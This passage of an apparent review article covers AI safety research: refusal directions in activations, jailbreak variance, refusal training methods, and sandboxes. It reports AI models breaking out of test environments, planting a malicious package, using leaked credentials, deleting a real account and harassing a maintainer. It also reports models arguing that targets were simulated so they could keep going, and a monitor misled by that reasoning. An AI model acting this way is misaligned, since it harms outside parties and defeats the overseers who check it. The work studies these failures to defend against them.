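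Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed, on their own hardware, and got models almost as different as if they had changed the seed. Models from these three runs correlated at only 0.844 with each other, compared with 0.814 for different seeds and 0.985 for models from a single run, all on the same recipe. Tiny differences in how graphics processors carry out the arithmetic apparently grow during training and cause this divergence.

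The data recipe had much more influence on how often a model failed than on where it failed. It accounted for 49% of the variation in average failure rates, compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 19% for the order of the safety examples. Chance therefore seems to affect where a model fails more than how often. These shares are rough, however, and the 95% interval for the recipe's share runs from 12% to 70%, so the data might matter less than the pretraining run even for the average failure rate.

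The correlations of about 0.8 also show that unrelated runs have much in common. Some jailbreaks are stronger than others, and some requests are easier to recognise as harmful. Chang and colleagues found that the most effective tenth of prompts on one model worked 93% as often on another run of the same recipe, so an attacker with a strong jailbreak can expect it to work on other runs. It is harder for an evaluator to identify the most dangerous attack, because the best of 91 attack templates on one model was still the best on another run of the same recipe in only 27% of pairs, compared with 67% for two models from the same run.

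The automatic judge also introduced errors. It often missed refusals, and its average failure rate was 53%, compared with 28% after a correction based on an audit of its labels. If the judge made the same mistake on two nearly identical responses, models from one run could look more alike than they are. When two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses by hand, the gap between the two kinds of pair was 0.156, compared with 0.203 when the judge labelled the same responses.

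### Do large models differ by chance too?

Chang and colleagues tested models of 150 million, 300 million and a billion weights. For the one recipe tested at all three sizes, the gap in correlation was 0.204, 0.211 and 0.171. The gap was smallest in the largest models, but three sizes within one family are too few to establish a trend, and commercial models are far larger.

The gap may be smaller in commercial models. Their developers use much more safety data, add known jailbreaks to it and keep testing and repairing the result, which should remove some of the weaknesses that differ between runs. The billion-weight models had only standard public safety training and complied with over a quarter of the jailbreaks even by the corrected estimate. A model that rarely complies can't differ as much from its twin in which jailbreaks succeed. But more safety data may not determine which cue a model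 uses if the harmful examples still share several. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita found that larger and more recent models also differed in which words made them refuse. The models' word rankings correlated with that of one reference model at between 0.36 and 0.76. Those models had different data and training, though, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference was due to chance.

A direct test would need several full pretraining runs of a large model on the same data, followed by identical safety training. This is expensive but feasible. Chang and colleagues cite a project that pretrained ten models of seven billion weights, at about 15,000 hours of processor time each, to study the effect of the initial weights. Until someone adds safety training to such a set, a developer who repeats pretraining on the same data has no good reason to assume that the old list of weaknesses still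 applies, and would do well to search for jailbreaks again.

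## What a model's decision to refuse depends on internally

Researchers can also study refusal by finding the activations that control it and working out what those activations respond to. The decision to refuse should depend on a signal of harm if refusal tuning works for its stated reason, but it may depend on alarming wording if the tuning works by accident, even when the model's activations also contain a signal of harm.

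### Finding a direction

We can treat a token's activations at one layer, usually several thousand numbers, as the coordinates of a point. If the points for harmful prompts tend to lie to one side of the points for harmless prompts, an arrow from the harmless group to the harmful group gives a direction for whatever separates them. Researchers usually calculate it as a difference of means:

direction = average activations on harmful prompts − average activations on harmless prompts.

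Suppose a model had only two activations per token. Two harmful prompts produce (3, 5) and (5, 5), which average (4, 5), and two harmless ones produce (0, 1) and (2, 1), which average (1, 1). Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives the direction (3, 4), and dividing that by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8). To score a new prompt, we multiply its activations by these two numbers and add the results. A prompt at (3, 3) scores 4.2, compared with 6.4 for the average harmful prompt and 1.4 for the average harmless one, so it is slightly closer to the harmful average.

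Researchers compare two directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the directions point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

A difference of means captures every average difference between the two sets of prompts, including differences unrelated to harm. For example, Chang and colleagues stopped using a "harm direction" that mostly reflected the last token of each instruction.

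### Why researchers change activations as well as reading them

A probe may find information about harm in activations that have no effect on the answer, just as a speedometer needle shows a car's speed without controlling it. To find out whether a direction affects the answer, researchers change the activations along it while the model is running. They may also make random changes of the same size to check that the effect is specific to that direction.

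In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. For each model, they used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to calculate a direction in its activations. When they added this direction to the activations, the models refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. When they suppressed the direction, the models answered harmful requests that they normally refused. These results suggest that refusal depended largely on one direction.

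Arditi and colleagues found a direction in models' activations that affects whether they refuse, but their results don't show that it is the only one, because they chose the most effective of many candidates. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, such as refusing because a request is unsafe or because it is too vague. However, pushing the activations along any of these directions had a similar effect on how often the model refused harmful and harmless requests.

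It is also unclear what the main direction represents. Adding it might have made the model represent yoga as harmful, or it might have made the model decline and then produce a plausible excuse. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared safety refusals with refusals for lack of knowledge, using 213 sets of four matched prompts. A set might include a request for a private person's phone number, a request for the number of someone who doesn't exist, and an answerable version of each. Across six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were closest. A question isn't harmful just because the model can't answer it, so much of the "refusal direction" seems to concern declining in general.

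### Registering harm without refusing

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for a signal of harm distinct from refusal. Chat software adds a few fixed tokens after the user's text to mark where the answer begins. The researchers compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last added token, using harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. For the harmful requests that the model answered, activations at the end of the instruction were closer to those for other harmful requests, while activations at the end of the added tokens were closer to those for harmless requests that the model answered. The first position therefore seemed to carry information about harm, and the second about the decision to refuse.

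To test for causal effects, Zhao and colleagues gave the model harmless instructions, each followed by a question about whether the prompt could cause harm, and had it answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harm direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". They conclude that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgement of harm.

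The test shows that the two directions have different effects, but the refusal direction might favour "No" whatever the model's judgement, because "No" is also a typical word of refusal. In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the researchers accepted that this direction may work shallowly, by producing words of refusal. When Reblitz-Richardson (2026) repeated the test in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, adding the harm direction reversed 33% of the answers from one Qwen model. An apparent effect on a Llama model disappeared in a better-controlled version of the test.

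If a model represents harm and refusal separately, it can recognize harm and still comply. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal but left the harm signal high. Refusal tuning may therefore fail to track harm even when the model already contains information about it. They proposed using the harm signal directly as a filter, which they call Latent Guard.

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested this idea on 15 open models. They first confirmed the separation with prompts that one model refused and another answered. A score that depends only on the prompt cannot predict both models' decisions, because the decisions are opposite. On a scale where 0 means a signal gives the same score for every model, the signal at the end of the instruction was at 0.04 and the one just before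 the answer was at 0.23.

The original Latent Guard had a median AUC of only 0.62 on 2,248 prompts reworded to make harmful requests sound more innocent or harmless ones more alarming. With 2,000 training examples of each kind, it reached 0.65, while a classifier that only counted words and short phrases reached 0.75. When its false-positive rate was matched to that of the models' own refusals, the original Latent Guard flagged 23% of the harmful prompts, while the models refused 32%.

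A trained probe at the same position did better, but overall only about as well as a classifier that represented the text without using the chat model. The probe was clearly better in all 15 models only on harmful requests wrapped in a persuasive argument. The activations therefore contain some information about harm that simpler classifiers miss, but the "harm signal" is partly a proxy based on wording. When researchers report that a model represents harm, they have usually measured a signal that accompanied harm in their examples.

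### Training the two signals to rise together

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *HARC* that the harm and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B were most similar around layer 12 and diverged most between layers 20 and 28. They also compared three kinds of successful jailbreak at layer 27. Prompts that gave the model a persona lowered the refusal signal but not the harm signal, and requests disguised as computer code lowered both. Requests rewritten by another language model lowered the harm signal but activated the refusal signal. The model still complied with these requests, so a high refusal signal at that layer does not guarantee a refusal.

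Chua and colleagues also averaged the activations over the first 32 tokens of the models' answers. The harm signal rose once a model began to write a harmful answer, even if it had been low for the prompt. The rise was strong for rewritten requests and weaker for those disguised as code. They conclude that a model recognises harmful content while producing it. However, they calculated the direction used to measure this signal by comparing harmful answers with answers to ordinary safe prompts, so it may partly reflect the answers' subject rather than their harmfulness. Harmless answers on the same subjects would be a better comparison.

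Their training method, HARC (short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling), is meant to make the two signals rise together. For a harmful prompt, the main part of the loss is

max(0, m − h) + max(0, m − f),

where h and f are the strengths of the harm and refusal signals and m is a minimum that both should reach. If m is 0.5, h is 0.6 and f is 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.4, and training raises the refusal signal. For a harmless prompt, the loss is max(0, h) + max(0, f), which pushes both signals down. The same rule applies to activations during the answer. Further terms train the model to write refusals and keep its answers to harmless prompts close to the original ones.

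The table gives average success rates for four kinds of jailbreak, and the share of harmless lookalikes from XSTest that each model refused.

| Training | Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B | Lookalikes refused, Llama | Attack success, Qwen2.5-7B | Lookalikes refused, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.0% | 10.9% | 63.2% | 9.1% |
| Ordinary refusal tuning, same data | 15.7% | 23.9% | 25.7% | 33.9% |
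| HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 13.3% | 2.6% |

Attack success fell by a factor of about 4.7 on both models. Ordinary refusal tuning used the same data, so the difference between the last two rows comes from the extra terms in the loss. Refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones also fell, which is particularly encouraging because a model that had only become more sensitive to alarming words would refuse more of these requests.

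The loss adds two separate penalties, so training can satisfy it by making each signal follow the labels independently, without making refusal depend on harm. Chua and colleagues describe the coupling as indirect, though the two directions became much more similar in the layers they trained.

HARC also helps less when the harm signal misses a harmful prompt. Attacks disguised as code still succeeded 29% of the time on Llama (down from 35%) and 34% on Qwen (down from 42%). Chua and colleagues explain that these prompts hardly activate either signal, so the training has little to strengthen. They did not test attacks designed with knowledge of the method.

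### What refusal reads in OLMo-3

Reblitz-Richardson's main experiment partly supports refusal tuning, because it suggests that the decision to refuse depends on a harm signal in at least one model, OLMo-3-7B. The experiment used 42 pairs of similar requests, such as one for help embezzling an employer's money and one for help handling it honestly. While the model processed one request in a pair, Reblitz-Richardson replaced part of its activations with the corresponding part from the other request. If this changed the internal refusal signal, the replaced part must have contained something that refusal depends on.

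To find out what that was, Reblitz-Richardson restricted the exchange to directions that separate morally loaded text from neutral text, and gradually increased the number of directions. The table shows the effect of each exchange as a share of the effect of exchanging everything. For comparison, it also shows the effect on the model's signal for approving or disapproving of an action.

| Moral directions exchanged | Effect on moral judgement | Effect on refusal |
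|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

Exchanging more moral directions kept increasing the effect on moral judgement, but the effect on refusal stopped growing after three. Exchanging a single harm direction had an effect of 33% on refusal, at least as large as any effect from the moral directions. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on a signal of harm but on little of the model's wider moral knowledge.

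This is better evidence than a probe could provide, because changing the signal changed how likely the model was to refuse. But if the harm direction reproduces only a third of the full effect, most of what affects refusal remains unidentified, and some of it could be wording. The paired requests necessarily differ in a few words, and the harm direction may be detecting those words. Zhang and colleagues found that a single alarming word shifts activations along the refusal direction, and that larger shifts accompany larger increases in refusal.

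OLMo-3's refusals also seem to depend on wording. Reblitz-Richardson wrote requests whose intent became steadily worse while the wording stayed as similar as possible, and the model refused only about 17% of the worst ones. Reblitz-Richardson attributes this to a mechanism that responds to the surface features of harmful requests.

The sample is also small. The 42 pairs combine an original set of 23 with a later set of 19, and the 95% interval for one measure of the gap between judgement and refusal includes zero (−0.07 to 0.39). Reblitz-Richardson measured an internal signal in this experiment and did not count refusals.

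Other models gave different results. In Llama-3.1-8B, exchanging the moral directions had an effect of 85% on refusal and 79% on judgement. Exchanging the harm direction alone had an effect of 59% on refusal, so refusal seems to draw on broad moral content. In Qwen2.5-7B, the effect on refusal was 54% for the moral directions and 38% for harm alone. Refusal in Qwen seems to draw on more than harm, but 19 pairs were too few to establish whether it draws on moral content as broadly as judgement does. For a fourth model, GPT-OSS-20B, the evidence that refusal draws on harm is only correlational.

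Reblitz-Richardson also compared versions of OLMo-3 from different stages of training. The moral directions formed during pretraining and largely survived the later stages. The final refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the closest equivalent before refusal tuning. Refusal tuning therefore seems to have built a mostly new mechanism in this model, only narrowly connected to what the model had already learned about right and wrong.

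### Several independent refusal mechanisms

If refusal depends on one direction, a jailbreak only has to suppress that direction. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, tried to build in redundancy by training the model in rounds. Each round identifies a direction that controls refusal and then teaches the model to refuse harmful prompts without using that direction or any found earlier.

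After ten rounds, Llama-3-8B could refuse by several routes. Adding any of three of the ten directions made it decline more than 90% of harmless requests. With all ten directions blocked, it complied with only 1% of harmful prompts. A version that had practised without only the latest direction in each round complied with 97%. Jailbreaks also suppressed the first five directions to different degrees, and none suppressed all of them. (The other five were barely active on any prompt.)

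Across five models and six kinds of jailbreak, attacks succeeded an average of 1.6% of the time against the defended models, compared with 28.4% against the original models. Three of the attacks searched for prompts against each defended model separately, which is a harder test than a fixed set of prompts. One attack that scrambled the text still succeeded 21.5% of the time on Gemma-2-9B.

The method makes refusal harder to disable, but there is little evidence that it changes what triggers refusal. Every round used the same harmful and harmless examples. If alarming wording distinguishes the harmful examples from the harmless ones, all the mechanisms could learn to react to that wording, and a harmful request without it would get past all of them.

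The results on harmless questions that look harmful are consistent with this worry. On average, the original models answered 92.4% of 50 safe XSTest questions and the retrained models answered 79.6%, even though the training data included 200 other XSTest questions. The figures are rough because there were only 50 questions, and most of the competing defences did worse. But a model that had learned to tell harm from alarming wording should not have answered fewer of these questions than before.

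### Changing the post-training method

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three ways of teaching refusal to models that had only been pretrained. The first used ordinary examples of refusals and helpful answers. The second added written reasoning about whether each request was safe. The third, preference optimisation, trained the model to favour a good answer over a bad one. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, in that order, on 420 harmful prompts (most of them disguised) and 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

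| Training | Attack success | Harmless lookalikes refused |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 34%, 31%, 7% | 60%, 36%, 62% |
| Examples with reasoning | 7%, 8%, 4% | 43%, 1%, 24% |
| Preference optimisation | 1%, 0%, 4% | 34%, 32%, 32% |

In all three models, the refusal directions produced by training on ordinary examples and by preference optimisation were more similar to each other than to the direction produced by training with reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the training method, as well as the data, shapes how a model computes refusal. The comparison with preference optimisation is imperfect because that method used a different number of prompts.

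A new direction doesn't necessarily mean that refusal depends on a new property, since two models can represent the same cue in different ways. The results on lookalikes are more informative. Training with reasoning reduced both attack success and refusals of lookalikes in every model, compared with training on ordinary examples, as we would expect if refusal had come to depend less on alarming words. Gemma changed the most, and refused almost none of the lookalikes. But Nguyen and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, so they may have missed refusals worded differently. On a separate collection of 2,000 jailbreaks, Gemma trained with reasoning still gave harmful answers 39% of the time, compared with 44% after training on ordinary examples and 3% after preference optimisation.

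## What sandboxes assume about the system inside them

Unlike filters and refusal tuning, a sandbox doesn't have to recognise harm. But people use sandboxes for two different jobs, and a good record at either may depend on an unstated assumption.

Testers often use the same sandbox to block a system's effects on the outside world and to learn how the system would behave there. But even a perfectly contained system may behave differently in the sandbox than it would outside. The table lists four properties that a good record can depend on.

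| Unstated property | Job | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| The operators configured the isolation correctly | Containing | There is a way out that nobody knows about |
| The system is unable or disinclined to leave | Containing | The system finds the way out and uses it |
| The system can't tell the test from reality | Observing | Conduct in the test differs from conduct elsewhere |
| Bad behaviour appears within the observation period | Observing | The record ends too early |

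If a sandbox's internet connection is open but the model never tries to use it, the log looks the same as if the connection were closed. Such a sandbox succeeds by accident, because it is meant to isolate the model but its good record depends on the model not being inclined to leave.

### Malware that stays quiet

Antivirus companies have long used observing sandboxes, which run a suspicious program on an isolated machine, often a virtual one (a computer simulated in software), and record what it does. The companies classify the program as malicious if it starts encrypting files, and tend to judge it safe if it does nothing harmful. But a malicious program may also do nothing harmful in a sandbox. Some check for signs of a sandbox and stay inactive if they find any, and others wait until the recording has probably ended.

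In *BareCloud*, Kirat, Vigna and Kruegel (2014) ran malware on physical computers with no monitoring software inside and compared its behaviour with what other analysis systems had recorded. Out of 110,005 recent samples, they identified 5,835 as evasive. Only the surroundings change in each comparison, so a difference in behaviour is good evidence that the program reacts to them. The method would miss a program that waited just as long on both kinds of machine before doing anything malicious.

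Defenders responded by disguising their virtual machines or replacing them with physical ones. *Spotless Sandboxes* (Miramirkhani, Appini and colleagues, 2017) then showed that sandboxes could still be detected because they usually lack the traces that build up on a computer in daily use. Simple rules based on these traces distinguished sandboxes from real users' computers with 92.86% accuracy. The researchers also built statistical models of normal wear to help operators make their sandboxes look used. With each of these repairs, defenders removed the signs they knew about but couldn't show that no others remained.

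### An open connection

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to retrieve a secret from a simulated company's computers. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but an error in the test environment, built by an outside partner, had left the connection open.

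Claude Mythos 5 did the most elaborate damage. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside computers installed the package, probably all belonging to security companies that scan new uploads. One of the computers leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a company's live database. Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company but found a real one with nearly the same name, then downloaded user records and deleted an account there. An internal research model and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 each broke into unrelated systems after losing access to their assigned targets.

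Anthropic believes none of this would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January 2026, but the company found it only in August, after its first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed it. Until then, a run in which the model had left the sandbox looked like an ordinary test. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

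The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, explains that AISI deliberately gave models open internet access and disabled some safety filters to find out what they could do. These tests depended on the models keeping to their task. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving their systems on July 28, 2026. AISI (2026) reports no real-world harm and concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

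### Disinclined to leave

Whether a model tries to leave its sandbox depends on the model and the task. Anthropic gave eight models software tasks that they could not complete without probing or breaking the boundary of a simulated sandbox. Mythos 5 attempted this in 59% of runs and an older model, Sonnet 4.6, in 70%. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. A leaky sandbox could therefore have no escapes while running Mythos 5.1 and still fail to contain another model.

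Some of the models in the real incidents also had no good way to stop. The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abort the task eight times during the run, but another configuration error kept the command from working. The internal research model lost its target because the environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. When researchers replayed that moment and offered a command for ending an impossible task without penalty, the model used it within four turns every time. Testers who want to rely on a model's restraint should at least let it end a task it can't complete.

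Whether an agent can break out of its sandbox is a separate question, and AISI introduced a benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, in March 2026 to test this. A low score applies only to the models tested, so it becomes less useful as newer models replace them.

### Reality mistaken for a test

In the Mythos 5 incident, the model was on the real internet and attacked while repeatedly stating that it was in a simulation. People who worry about using sandboxes to observe models usually imagine the opposite problem, a model that recognises a test and behaves better than it otherwise would.

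On July 30, Anthropic said that its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of the simulation. It withdrew this explanation in September, saying that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on the model's statements. One reason for the withdrawal was an experiment in which separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each result from the incident out of context. They judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly reached that conclusion in only three cases, about 1% of its actions.

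Researchers tested what the models' behavior depended on by editing the transcripts shortly before a harmful step and having the models continue from there. The next table shows how often two of the models went on to take the harmful step.

| Model | Information added | Share that went on |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to the PyPI plan | None | About 45% |
| | Signs that the internet was real | About 45% |
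| | A plain statement that the host was on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
| Opus 4.7, on finding the real company | None | 69% |
| | A record showing a business registered years ago | 67% |
| | A banner saying that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all only reading data |
| | A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

When there were signs that the target was real, the share of replays in which Mythos 5 said that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model's actions stayed the same. Evidence that the company was real made no difference to Opus 4.7, because the model already acknowledged this and took the company to be part of the exercise. Evidence about permission did change its conduct. The internal research model, by contrast, backed off every time researchers started its reasoning with a statement that the company was real, and never did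 when the statement was that the internet was simulated.

The behavior of three models in similar tests therefore depended on different things. Clear rules about permission were enough for Opus 4.7, but an evaluator would have been wrong to assume the same of Mythos 5. A reminder of the task's scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% after the model had taken three more turns.

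Anthropic points out that these replays begin with a long record of the model's own harmful actions, so they may partly measure a tendency to continue whatever is already under way.

The false statements also misled one of the company's monitors, a language model that checks transcripts afterwards for sabotage or recklessness. It flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on the written reasoning, which described the environment as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half. An observing sandbox can fail in the same way if the people or programs watching it rely on the model's own account of where it is.

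### AISI's replay of its own incident

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the attack on the software project. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the internet was live. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while another program simulated the results of its actions so that nothing reached the real internet. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person and whether the maintainer was in scope.

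After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would do harm. It went on attacking in every sample, even with all 16. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 samples. (With so few samples, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.)

The result is strong evidence against the most innocent explanation, that the model would have stopped if it had known the maintainer was real. It also shows how little an evaluator can learn by interviewing a model. Someone who had only asked Mythos 5 about the attack would have got the right answer and concluded that the model would hold back. Six of the seven models in this part of the study frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between what the models said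 and what they did depended on the question, and it was clear in only three of them when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real.

The replay starts after the model has already prepared such an attack, so it can't show how often a model would begin one. It also doesn't explain the inconsistency. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that safety training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they say testing this would require detailed information about the training. Real operators would also normally put a prohibition in their instructions, where a model might give it more weight than in a summary of its own work.

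The replay was itself a simulation. If a model attacked because it suspected this, the attack would be weaker evidence of how it would behave on a live network. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, out of the replay because it showed so much awareness of being in a simulation that they could not trust the results.

For the other models, between 11% and 57% of attacking runs, depending on the model, included explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Mythos 5's reasoning often included arguments that the maintainer was simulated, and some were plainly invalid. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though plenty of human programmers keep such a file. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found pointed towards a simulation. Honest mistakes would probably have gone both ways, so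 the pattern suggests that the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue.

### Different suspicions, different conduct

Suspecting a test can affect a model's behaviour in different ways. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) studies the written reasoning of Qwen3-32B, an open model, in 500 responses to each of 55 harmful prompts. The paper sorts the responses by whether the model mentioned being tested and what purpose it attributed to the test.

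| What the reasoning mentioned | Share of responses | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 65% | 35% |
| A test of ability, such as following instructions | 10% | 43% |
| A test of safety, such as willingness to refuse | 11% | 80% |
| Both | 7% | 54% |
| A test, with no stated purpose | 4% | 77% |

The prompts could explain part of this, because a more obviously dangerous request might both prompt thoughts of a safety test and be easier to refuse. But among responses to the same prompts, the model still complied 57% of the time when it mentioned a test of ability and 25% when it mentioned a test of safety. It is unclear whether these remarks affect compliance, since a model already heading towards a refusal may be more likely to remark that someone is testing its limits. Zhuang and Aranguri tried to settle this by inserting such remarks into the model's reasoning, but their paper is inconsistent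 about which way the insertions pushed the model. They chose these prompts because the prompts produced many mentions of testing, so the shares in the table would be lower for ordinary prompts.

Agents seem to behave worse when they think they are in a simulation, and better when they think their alignment (whether they act as developers intend) is being tested. Anthropic built simulated capture-the-flag tasks that could only be solved by going outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or planting a malicious package, in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for Mythos 5.1 and 31% for Opus 5. In every harmful run, the model had stated that something about the situation was fake. By contrast, Järviniemi and colleagues saw no attacks from the newer Claude Opus 5.5 in their replay, and think this may be partly because it more often noted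 that someone might be evaluating its alignment.

A test may make a model look more dangerous than it would be with real targets, if the model attacks only because it has correctly worked out that the targets are fake. It may also make a model look safer, if the model holds back because it suspects that the testers are measuring its restraint. These errors don't reliably cancel out, and an evaluator who sees only the final rate of bad behaviour can't tell how much each contributes.

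As a precaution, Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model wrote that it was in a simulation. Mythos 5 wrote the same thing on the real internet, so the statement is a poor guide to whether the behaviour would stop there. Anthropic suspects that training contributes to this habit, though it found no definite cause. Many training environments are simulations, so models may lean towards that conclusion when uncertain. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, it justified reckless or dishonest actions on the grounds that a website or application was fake, though the rate fell over the course of training. The websites in those episodes were fake, and the habit did no damage until the model reached real ones.

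Hiding the test from the model is the obvious remedy, as it was for malware, and it can partly work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a test environment whose transcripts the tested models could not reliably tell from real deployment. But an environment can reveal more than its builders intend. In April 2026, AISI reported that it had put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox and tried to keep the agent from learning where it was. The agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

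### Misconduct late in a run

The incidents also show that a short test can miss a failure that appears late in a run. In the run that Anthropic examined most closely, Opus 4.7 attacked its intended target for about 1,800 of the run's 2,074 actions before it found the real company. If a test had ended after 1,500 actions, the model would have appeared to keep to its task. The internal research model also worked as intended until its target disappeared, about a third of the way through its run. The runs in these incidents each took about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

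A single transcript in which a model stops its attack is weak evidence of restraint, even if it looks like a safeguard working. The internal research model stopped its attack when it recognised a real company's name, but when the researchers replayed that moment many times, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases. If each further ten actions carried the same independent chance, the model would have about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. If the chances were not independent, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

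### What good behaviour in a test supports

Suppose a model would misbehave in 5% of real tasks of a certain kind, and testers run 100 similar tasks in a sandbox. If the model behaves the same way in both places, the chance of seeing no misconduct is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so a clean result would be strong evidence that the real rate is lower. Now suppose the model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those. The chance of misconduct in each test falls to 0.5%, and the chance of a clean result rises to 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. A clean result would then be only weak evidence that the real rate is below 5%.

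More clean sandbox runs would strengthen the evidence about how the model behaves in deployment only if it fails to recognise some of the tests. Judging a clean record therefore requires separate evidence about how well the model can tell a test from deployment, and whether it behaves differently when it can.

Good behaviour in a sandbox shows only that the model can behave well on these tasks with these tools, and that it probably will again under the same conditions, including any that suggest a test. Conditions can matter even when the model does not detect a test. Gringras ran six models both directly and inside software that splits a task among several copies of the model. On identical questions about sycophancy, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points worse inside this software, and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points better. A developer who tests a model on its own and then deploys it inside such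 software is assuming that it will behave similarly in both, which may not be true.

### Enforcing isolation and testing it

A developer can do more about containment than about observation, because isolation doesn't depend on what a model thinks of its surroundings. After the incidents, Anthropic hardened its test environments and added monitors that halt a run when a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet. It also set requirements for outside partners that run unreleased models without the usual safeguards. Anthropic says AISI no longer turns on internet access by default in its security tests. The monitors react only when a model tests the boundary or gets through it, but a developer can also look for holes in advance by having a capable model continually try to escape.

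Continual testing addresses the error behind the four Claude incidents. A correct configuration may become wrong after someone changes a setting or connects a new tool. Attempting an escape can reveal this kind of error, which wouldn't show up in a log where nothing happened. Instead of relying on the model being disinclined to escape, the test directly checks the isolation that was the stated basis for using a sandbox.

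As with any adaptive attack, a failed attempt to escape doesn't prove that there is no way out. When the attacker is itself a model, the result also depends on whether it made a full effort and reported what it found. A model that found a way out and didn't report it would produce the same report as a model that found nothing. Engineers could catch some of these failures by opening holes on purpose and checking whether the testing model reports them.

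Isolating a model from the internet stops it from attacking anyone there, but doesn't show what it would do with a connection, which many deployed agents have. Isolation can even make the model's behavior harder to observe, because the sandbox has to simulate the internet's responses and the model may notice, as GPT-6 Astra did in AISI's replay. Stricter isolation gives a capable model more reason to conclude that nothing in its surroundings is real.

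## How to test which property a technique follows

A good score doesn't show which property produced it, but a tester can find out with a series of checks. The early checks below take little effort, and their results guide the later ones.

1. Name the suspected proxy precisely enough that two people would agree on which inputs have it. "Odd text" is too vague, but "perplexity above 1,000 under GPT-2" is not.
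2. Before seeing any results, write down what should go wrong if the technique relies on that proxy, as Pratap and colleagues did in their audit. A predicted number is easier to refute than "performance will fall".
3. Build matched inputs that separate the proxy from the target, so that some have both, some have neither and some have only one.
4. On the ordinary test set, run a simple baseline that sees only the proxy, such as a length count. If it scores as well as the technique, the test set can't show that the technique does anything more.
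5. Run a leave-one-dataset-out test. If the technique involves no training, leave out each dataset when choosing the threshold instead.
6. If the model's internals are accessible, change the signal that supposedly drives the decision and check whether the decision changes.
7. Let an attacker who knows how the technique works, and knows the results of the earlier checks, adapt to it.

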